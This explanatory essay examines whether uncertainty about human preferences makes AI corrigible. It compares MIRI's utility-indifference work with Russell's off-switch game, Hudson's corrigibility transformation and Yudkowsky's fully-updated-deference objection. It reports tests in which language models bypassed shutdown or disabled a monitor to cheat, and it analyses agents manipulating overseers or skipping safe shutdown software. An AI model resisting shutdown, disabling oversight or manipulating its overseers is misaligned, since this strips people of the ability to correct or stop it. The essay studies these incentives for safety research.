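# Does uncertainty about human preferences make an AI corrigible? Russell's claim and MIRI's corrigibility agenda

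## The shutdown problem and MIRI's study of utility indifference

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates, or helps with, attempts by the people responsible for it to correct it, change it or switch it off. Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty about human preferences makes an AI corrigible, or whether its designers must build in acceptance of shutdown separately. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues argue that an AI will let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want and treats their actions as evidence about it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already denied in *Corrigibility* (2015) that such uncertainty is enough. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and their co-author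 Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Russell and MIRI both describe an AI as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. If a robot's utility function counts cups of coffee delivered, an action with a 90% chance of delivering one cup has an expected utility of 0.9.

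Such a robot has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, although nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it cannot deliver coffee once it is off. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a robot reprogrammed to make tea will deliver less coffee, which is what its present utility function counts. Almost any fixed utility function gives an agent these reasons, even if the agent fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

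Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes that the argument carries over to real systems, objecting that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. MIRI's argument does not depend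 on these tests, because it concerns agents that competently maximize a utility function, and today's language models may not be such agents.

### What the 2015 paper asked for

Soares and colleagues listed four properties of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

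*Corrigibility* rejects penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch, as it rejects uncertainty about the utility function, as a way to get all this. An agent under a penalty still stands to gain if its programmers form a false belief, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to beat them. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. It calls instead for a system that "never experiences such incentives in the first place".

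Writing a shutdown routine into the code does not help either if the agent can edit its code. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains that an agent has a reason to delete the routine if it still searches for ways to make paperclips and can predict how the routine will affect paperclip production. Accepting shutdown therefore has to be part of what the agent maximizes.

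To study whether that is possible, the authors cut the problem down to a single button and three steps. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then it takes a second action, $a_2$. The programmers have written a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

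1. $U$ gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no reason to press the button itself or otherwise to cause a press.
4. $U$ gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

Without the fifth requirement, a machine that does nothing would qualify. The third is there because an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button might deliberately do something harmful to make its programmers press it. Thorstad drops the third requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might rightly encourage people to shut it down.

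### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and give the agent a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's ordinary first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. The agent could instead persuade its programmers not to press the button, which would cut the chance of a press to 10% but reduce the value of the no-press outcome to 9. The ordinary action has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c$, and the manipulative one $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$, so the agent prefers manipulation whenever $c$ is below 7.75. If a different manipulation raised the chance of a press to 90%, with the same reduction in value, the agent would prefer it to the ordinary action whenever $c$ is above 10.25.

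The first two theorems in *Corrigibility* generalize this. However much utility an action sacrifices, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile if it makes a press less likely, and a high enough reward makes it worthwhile if it makes a press more likely. In the example, a safe band lies between the two thresholds, but it narrows as manipulation sacrifices less utility. If each trick lowers utility by only 0.1, the band runs from 9.775 to 10.025.

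*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal explanation of the paper, points out that this problem is not specific to shutdown. Anyone who faces a gamble with two unequal prizes will give up a little of one prize for a large enough improvement in the odds. Setting $c$ to exactly 10 makes the prizes equal, which works in a toy case where the designers know in advance how much utility normal operation offers, but fails once that amount can change. An agent that wins a lottery then has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, because normal operation has become worth more than shutdown, while an agent that suffers a loss has a reason to get it pressed.

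### Utility indifference

So the reward for shutdown has to move with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues defined

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if there is no press} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press} \end{cases}$$

with the correction term

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

$E$ is the expected value, assuming that the agent has taken action $a_1$ and that the condition after the bar holds. The first term of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if the button had stayed up. The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects under $U_S$ once the button is down. When $f$ is added to $U_S$ and the expectation is taken, the two $U_S$ terms cancel, leaving $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, which is exactly the utility the agent expects without a press.

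This has two benefits. First, when the agent chooses its second action, it has already taken $a_1$, so $f$ is a constant and cannot affect the choice. If the agent sees that the button has been pressed, it therefore does what $U_S$ rewards and shuts down. Second, when the agent chooses its first action, it will not give up even a small amount of $U_N$ merely to make a press more or less likely. It chooses as a pure $U_N$-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

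The idea goes back to a short technical report. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would deal with the detonator before defecting. But an AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to do so, and its defection would probably leave the explosives in human hands. Armstrong's method uses a chance event with two possible results, preferably a quantum measurement, and arranges for one result to set off the explosives. In worlds with that result, the method corrects the AI's utility function by subtracting the expected utility of those worlds and adding the expected utility of the matching worlds where the event went the other way. This correction has the same form as $f$, and it requires access to the AI's utility function but no understanding of what the function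 rewards. Arbital credits the report with the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem. Armstrong warned that an AI which improves itself might find ways to undermine the point of the indifference, and the 2015 paper showed that this worry was justified.

### The coin and the construction site

The first failure comes from the phrase "if there is no press". Suppose that under $U_N$ the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ given no press is 10. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the correction term gives the agent that same 10. Building the arm therefore raises expected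 utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

With longer odds the behaviour gets worse. The agent could take a gamble with a tiny chance of success and arrange its own shutdown in every case where it loses, which violates the third desideratum. It could also violate the second, because if someone else had built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would gain by removing it. *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that realizes people would switch it off on hearing what it regards as very good news, and so has an incentive to change those people. The paper suggests that this failure might be fixable by having the agent reason about what its actions cause rather than what they would be evidence for.

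The other failure looked harder to them. Suppose an agent running a construction project must write the control software for heavy machinery. Software that safely halts the machines on a shutdown command takes slightly longer to write. Say the project is worth 99 under $U_N$ with the safe software and 100 without it, while under $U_S$ a shutdown is worth 0 with the safe software and −1,000 without it, because the machines keep running. With the safe software, the correction term is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent gets 0 + 99 = 99 if the button is pressed. Without it, the correction term is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The correction cancels the entire loss, and the agent skips the safe software to gain one unit. By the paper's Theorem 6, this holds however small the gain under $U_N$ and however large the loss under $U_S$. An indifferent agent will not give up any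 utility under $U_N$ to keep its subsystems, successors or later versions responsive to the button. Arbital's general moral is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

This failure exposes a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata. Read strictly, the fifth requires an agent to behave exactly like a $U_N$-maximizer until the button is pressed, so the agent cannot also spend effort on keeping its creations obedient, as the fourth requires. Someone also has to decide how much effort is right, since an agent told to preserve shutdown above all else might consume great resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues also admitted that they had taken $U_S$ for granted, though it would have to specify, for example, whether a machine halfway through putting up a building should stop immediately or first take down what it has built. They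 concluded that no corrigible solution to the shutdown problem existed yet, called the problem "wide-open", and raised the possibility that a solution would have to abandon utility maximization altogether.

### The desiderata since 2015

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed the proposed algorithms and found none that satisfied all of the 2015 criteria. The closest to utility indifference was causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. It evaluates each action as if an outside intervention had set the button, so the button's position gives no evidence about anything else. According to Carey and Everitt, this gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that resist it, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead replaces the single utility function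 with several, ranked in strict order with the task last. It proves that, over a single step, the best policy meets every desideratum except the fourth.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) returns to the 2015 list and offers a method for turning a goal that resists changes into one that accepts them. The method first makes the agent short-sighted. The agent receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, and that reward equals the total it would expect from that action onwards under the original goal. The agent then has no stake in its own future, but the reward still favours actions that block shutdown, because their expected total under the original goal is higher.

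Next, Hudson gives the agent a free way to refuse. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects any update to its goal (shutdown counts as an update) and one that accepts it. In *defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the same work, the shutdown button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button. This sounds like a step backwards, but an agent that can refuse for nothing has no reason to pay for sabotage. The last move takes away the reason to refuse: both versions of an action earn what the rejecting version would have earned, and the accepting version earns a small bonus $\delta$ on top. If $Q(a, \text{reject})$ is the value that the original goal assigns to taking action $a$ and rejecting updates, the new reward is

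$$R(a, \text{reject}) = Q(a, \text{reject}), \qquad R(a, \text{accept}) = Q(a, \text{reject}) + \delta.$$

Suppose working normally is worth 10 to an agent that refuses shutdown, and unplugging the switch first reduces that to 9. Under the new goal, working normally scores 10, or $10 + \delta$ if the agent accepts shutdown requests. Unplugging the switch first scores 9, or $9 + \delta$ if it accepts them. The agent therefore works normally and accepts shutdown requests. It earns the bonus whether or not a request ever comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

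Like utility indifference, Hudson's recipe gives a shut-down agent the utility it would have had otherwise. Under utility indifference, that is the utility it would have had if nobody had pressed the button, and the fact that nobody pressed it can be evidence about how a coin landed. Hudson instead uses the utility the agent would have had if it had refused to shut down, because its refusal isn't evidence about anything. In the coin example, an agent that refuses shutdown still faces tails half the time, with or without the arm, so the arm is worth no more than watching.

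Hudson claims that the basic recipe meets the first, second, third and fifth desiderata, and its guarantee of undiminished performance lasts until an update request arrives. The recipe works only if sabotage lowers the agent's score, since an action that blocks updates without lowering it scores as well as one that leaves them alone. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had made a similar recommendation for indifferent agents. It advised designers to make tampering reduce the agent's utility, because the correction term does not cancel a separate reason to press or disable the button, such as a side effect that gets more cars built.

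The fourth desideratum requires an extension, in which Hudson lets an agent refuse updates on behalf of everything it creates and adds a penalty for creating agents that are not corrigible. Someone must first specify which actions count as creating such agents. Hudson concedes that where these agents would be very useful, the original agent has an incentive to avoid the specified set of actions "on a technicality". Soares and colleagues made the same objection to penalties in general.

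Hudson tested the basic recipe in two gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves between squares. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented a legitimate command and the other an illegitimate one. The agent could use buttons to disable either tile, but was meant to disable only the illegitimate one. In the second, the agent earned reward for picking any fruit, ripe or unripe, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Hudson compared the transformed goal with standard training, with small and large rewards for accepting, and with an agent that could not refuse.

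| Training | Legitimate shutdown accepted (both tiles active) | Update accepted (most fruit) | Update accepted (least fruit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Standard | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 96% | 74% |
| No power to refuse | 0% | 30% | 65% |

Since the tile sent its command only 90% of the time, 89% is about as high as the first figure could go. The agents in the last row, which could not refuse, learned to avoid the request. When only the legitimate tile was active, they pushed a disabling button in 80% of runs, and in the second world they mostly left supervised fruit alone. *Corrigibility* (2015) predicted this behaviour for an agent that is restrained but whose incentives are unchanged.

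These worlds are tiny, and a reader of Hudson's informal account doubted that the result would scale, partly because trained systems may not end up pursuing the reward used to train them. Hudson answered that the transformed reward reinforces corrigible behaviour whether or not they do. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later version of the work presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, adds a test on language models. Hudson told three models to cheat on impossible coding tasks while a monitor was running that they could turn off. They turned it off in 33%, 88% and 100% of tasks. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they did so in 0%, 3% and 0%. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show little more than that they follow instructions.

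## Russell's case that uncertainty gives a reason to defer

MIRI's researchers started from an agent with a fixed goal and looked for a term to add, so that the agent would lose nothing by shutting down. Russell objects to the fixed goal itself. *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, proposes a different way of building AI, based on three principles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later article, Russell restates them:

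1. A machine has no objective except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell argues that a machine built on the principles will accept shutdown, even though none of them mentions an off switch. In his lecture slides, he reasons that a person might switch the robot off, but only if it is doing something wrong. The robot does not know exactly what counts as wrong, but it knows that it doesn't want to do anything wrong, so it should let the person press the switch. The slides list deferring to people, asking permission and allowing shutdown as optimal solutions to the robot's decision problem, so designers would not have to add them as separate rules. Russell had already made the claim in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific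 American, 2016), where he wrote that a robot's incentive to keep its off switch intact "derives directly from its uncertainty about human values".

Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only if the robot can learn more about its goal. If it can't, it can average the possible goals and pursue the average like any fixed goal, with the usual reasons to protect itself from shutdown. Russell accepts this, but points out that averaging fails once the robot may receive further evidence about the goal. His third principle provides that evidence.

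Russell and his colleagues study such machines through assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a human and a robot share the human's utility function, but only the human knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible utility function (its prior) and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

### The off-switch game

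*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Russell and a fourth researcher, applied this framework to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, told the AI risk podcast AXRP that MIRI's paper had partly inspired the work. Another motive was that many AI researchers who heard Russell speak did not see why a machine with a task would have a reason to stay switched on.

In the game, the robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. $U$ is negative if the action would do harm, and switching the robot off counts as 0. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

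- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it intends to do and wait. The human then either lets the action go ahead, which is worth $U$, or presses the switch, which is worth 0.

In the model, the robot decides whether the human gets a say. Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast that he and his coauthors wanted to study a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the robot had to be able to bypass it.

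Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Waiting then has an expected utility of $E[\pi(U)U]$. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected utility. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)U] - \max\{E[U], 0\}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 75% chance of being worth +10 and a 25% chance of being worth −20. A rational human, in the paper's sense, allows every action that helps and stops every action that harms.

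| Robot's choice | If the action is good (75%) | If the action is bad (25%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 7.5 |

The robot's best alternative to waiting is to act, so $\Delta$ is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes the example. If the human is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting keeps the good outcomes, which switching off would lose, and replaces every harmful outcome of acting at once with a 0. Even a small doubt is enough to make waiting better. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was worth +10, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

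Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers a rational decision maker's expected utility. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses nothing by checking a forecast, since they can ignore it, and they gain if it might change their mind. In the game, the robot learns from the human's response whether $U$ is positive or negative before any harm occurs.

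Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (fourth edition, 2020) summarizes the result by stating that a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The "only if" holds for the robot in this game, which gains nothing from the human's veto if it already knows whether the action is good. It is too strong for machines in general, because MIRI's fixed reward for shutdown also gives an agent an incentive to shut down, though it gives the agent a reason to manipulate people too.

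### A press that carries information

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist the switch or to keep it working, which is why the one on the construction site skipped the safe software. The robot in the off-switch game does have a reason to keep the switch working. If the switch were broken, the robot's best option would be to act, with an expected utility of 2.5. With a working switch, its expected utility is 7.5, so it would give up any amount of utility less than 5 to get the switch repaired. It also wouldn't gain by tricking a rational human into pressing the switch or leaving it alone, because a trick could only replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

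Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this difference to how the human is modeled. Suppose the press is a chance event that shuts the robot down a quarter of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875, less than the 2.5 from acting, so the robot bypasses the switch. A rational human would also press it a quarter of the time, but only when the action is bad, and waiting would be worth 7.5. When the press is independent of $U$, waiting is a lottery between acting and switching off, so it cannot be worth more than the better of the two. They compare this case to MIRI's results, in which the best the designers could achieve was an agent indifferent to the switch.

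On the podcast, Hadfield-Menell drew the contrast more sharply, arguing that the 2015 model has no human from whom the agent could learn about its utility function, and that indifference is what remains when an agent has nothing more to learn. If he is right, which result applies to a future system would depend on what that system believes about its goal and the people overseeing it.

### Humans who make mistakes

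A real human will sometimes press the switch when the action is good, or leave it alone when the action is bad. If the human in the example errs with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth

$$0.75 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.25 \times 20 \times e = 7.5 - 12.5e.$$

This exceeds 2.5, the value of acting, only when $e$ is below 40%. Above that, the robot estimates that disabling the switch is better for the human. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the lower the human's error rate must be for it to wait. If it is 99% sure, it waits only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. If it is certain, any chance of a mistaken press is enough to make it act.

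Russell and his coauthors think that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a driverless car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be reckless, because the car knows quite well what it is supposed to do and the child could not judge whether it was doing it. Hadfield-Menell extended the point to adults on the podcast, since a passenger who has to turn their attention back to the road may at first drive worse than the car would. This departs from MIRI's first desideratum, which asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, even if it distrusts that person's judgement.

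A fixed error rate is also crude, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore uses a second model of the human, in which

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the human becomes rational, and as it grows, the human's choice approaches a coin toss. With $\beta = 20$, the human in the example would allow the good action 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.3. With $\beta = 40$, those figures are 56% and 38%, and waiting is worth only 2.3, so the robot acts without waiting.

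Theorem 2 gives a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, so the last term is what the robot would expect to lose if overruling happened at random. That loss is offset by the robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, multiplied by a measure of how well the human's decisions track the truth. This measure uses $\pi'(U)$, the rate at which the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. If either factor is zero, nothing offsets the loss, so deference requires both an uncertain robot and a human whose decisions are informative.

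A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. Suppose the evidence supports 99% confidence in the action, and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9. If the designer gives the robot only 75% confidence, it will wait, and the human will lose about 0.8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it had to choose among. They concluded that overconfident agents will be difficult to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. They also acknowledged that their game lasts a single round and that the human's decision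 is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the game so that the robot uses machine-learning models to learn the human's utility function from stated preferences. They proved that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational human. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot can stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility function, which rules out systems that produce a single best estimate.

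Benavoli and colleagues also identify a way developers could weaken deference by accident. People who train language models often ask a person to choose the better of two answers. If she cannot compare the two but has to pick one anyway, she may pick differently next time, and the robot will treat her as an unreliable judge. For the shutdown problem itself, Benavoli and colleagues supplemented uncertainty with a rule that gave the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, so that no gain on another task could outweigh it. Russell's argument was supposed to make such dedicated rules unnecessary.

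### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, often with ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A robot that tracks every goal a person might have, and plans under that uncertainty, must do an enormous amount of computation. It also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, made a large advance on this. An AI assistant helped a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the player could see the blueprint, and there were more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. The pair gained a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lost a point for each incorrect one.

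A standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns by trial and error, barely worked. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

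The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated human based on recordings of five people. The simulated human placed or removed 245 blocks on average when working alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

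The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. The assistant treated a person's interference as evidence about the goal, which is the mechanism Russell's argument relies on. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not test shutdown. Both players could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and neither had a switch to press or disable. They discuss resistance to human control only in a footnote, about an attempt to fix the standard method by rewarding the assistant for its own actions alone. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting and taking those actions itself.

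## Whether deference survives learning and design errors

Soares and colleagues had objected to this kind of argument before the off-switch game existed. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans. The AI does not know what satisfies people most, and the programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are unhappy. Such an AI would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off to stop it from drugging people.

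This AI is uncertain and learns from people, but the programmers made their mistake in the rule that turns observations into a goal, and the AI is not uncertain about that rule. It therefore treats a complaint as information about how satisfied people are, and perhaps as a sign that it chose the wrong drug. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but admitted they were not close to formalizing one.

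### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky later developed the objection into what he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example and prints an exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky. In the example, an AI assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

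Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If the AI now picks one of the two remaining products, or makes half of each, it can expect 50. Suppose it also believes that people would achieve 60 without it, because they tend to pursue what they want. The AI then expects a better result from being shut down than from guessing, so it lets the programmer reach the switch. With a million possible goals instead of two, a guess would be almost worthless, and people could be far less competent and still do better than the AI.

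Yudkowsky argues that the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which product they want, and then make that product. This is worth 100 minus the utility lost to learning, so the AI prefers it to shutdown unless that loss exceeds 40. Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to pay attention to people only until it has learned all it can.

The AI could resist shutdown even before it finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will one day know enough to do better than people, it has a reason to protect itself today, because shutdown would prevent it from reaching that point.

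Yudkowsky argues that making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve would not keep it deferential, because the AI would lose its reason to defer. It accepted shutdown because it expected people to do well by the right goal, whichever that was. If people behave differently depending on which goal is right, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If they would behave the same way whichever goal is right, and still do fairly well, a more capable AI can probably find something that does better by all the candidate goals. If nothing the AI could observe bears on which goal is right, it will treat the average of the candidates as its fixed goal.

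None of this would matter if the AI ended up with the right goal. In the example it can't, because people want neither paperclips nor staples, and its prior doesn't allow for that possibility. It would also resist having that prior replaced, just as the coffee robot resists being made to prefer tea. Yudkowsky thinks a solution would need an AI that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after accounting for people's objections, and that this may require a new idea.

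The off-switch game already contains a mild form of the problem. In the example where the robot's action is worth +10 or −20, let $p$ be the robot's confidence that the action is good. It waits for the human only if the human's error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e < \frac{20(1-p)}{10p + 20(1-p)}.$$

The limit falls from 2% at 99% confidence to 0.2% at 99.9%. A robot that keeps learning will therefore eventually stop waiting, unless the human's judgement improves as fast as the robot's.

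The robot may stop deferring sooner if it can learn without the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult them, and only then decide whether to act. At 75% confidence, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.25. If the robot could settle the question itself, and doing so reduced its payoff by 1, it would expect 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 and would disable the switch. With a perfectly rational human, waiting would be worth the full 7.5, so the robot would not have this reason to disable it.

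### Russell's replies

In an exchange printed in Astral Codex Ten, Russell first disputed the post's claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. He thought this was true at most of AIs based on deep learning, and noted that even the game-playing program AlphaZero relies on old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky granted that engineers can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds that they fully understand. He doubted that they could make such a system pursue real paperclips rather than camera images of them. AssistanceZero has since used deep learning to play an assistance game, but it did so in Minecraft, a simulated world of the kind Yudkowsky had granted.

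Russell also rejected the complaint that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, since somebody still has to write the rule for learning them. He argued by analogy that someone asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he answered that the AI will still resist shutdown if the rule leads it to learn the wrong goal.

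On shutdown, Russell replied that his AI starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. He said that while it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing, and that it should never become certain of something false. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop investigating and act without being certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and that it can foresee reaching that point.

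Russell then applied the off-switch game to Yudkowsky's extra option, "Do nothing, keep observing." This is itself an action, which the robot can announce and the human can veto. If observing might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a train track, the robot has a reason to wait for the human's answer. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asked, "what's the issue?" His reply works as long as the robot believes that the human's veto is good evidence about the goal it is trying to serve. The AI in the paperclip example does not believe this, because it expects to do better than people whether they want red paperclips or yellow staples, and so it regards a veto as a mistake.

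Russell objected that MIRI had assumed an AI whose prior gives zero probability to every goal except making paperclips in one of three colours, and so had only repeated the point that an AI with a fixed goal won't want anyone to switch it off. He added that a prior could leave out the true utility function and still be good enough, if it included one that was 0.1% different. People would then get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

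But Russell measures the difference by how well people fare once the AI has maximized the wrong function, and Yudkowsky disputes how well they would fare. Two utility functions can agree about nearly every situation people have met and still rank very different worlds highest when an AI is powerful enough to choose among all of them. Yudkowsky holds that any rule anyone can now state would lead the AI to a utility function so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything of value. An AI with a perfect rule would not need correction, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so a programmer who left out one line of code could not put it back.

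Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who discussed the question with Russell, understands Russell's defence to be more modest. On his account, Russell accepts that inferring what people want may be hard in the limit, but thinks that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that designers always have a good enough prior for the systems they are building. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach is a brief stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

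Ivan Vendrov argues that "fully updated deference" misnames the problem. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI gives the true utility function a probability of zero. Vendrov considers an AI whose candidates include the true function. That AI refuses shutdown only if it believes it can serve people's real goal better than they can. If it is right, people lose nothing by their own standards, and if it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake of a kind that more capable AIs should make less often. He thinks the remaining problems are the danger of a bad prior and the effort needed to keep an AI's beliefs accurate when developers are rewarded for building systems that act effectively. He does not conclude that Russell's approach works, and he accepts that reasoning with a broad enough prior could be intractable.

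I find no gap in Vendrov's reasoning about an AI whose prior includes the truth, but if the prior excludes the truth, making the AI more capable will not correct the error.

An AI that is uncertain about human preferences can judge its mistakes only by the goals it considers possible. Russell's conclusion that this uncertainty makes it defer to people therefore holds only if its prior includes the right goal or a close substitute, it has a sound model of how behaviour reveals that goal, and people's vetoes are informative. Yudkowsky's opposing conclusion holds only if the AI's learning ends at the wrong goal and the AI can prevent people from switching it off while it learns.

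### A sign error

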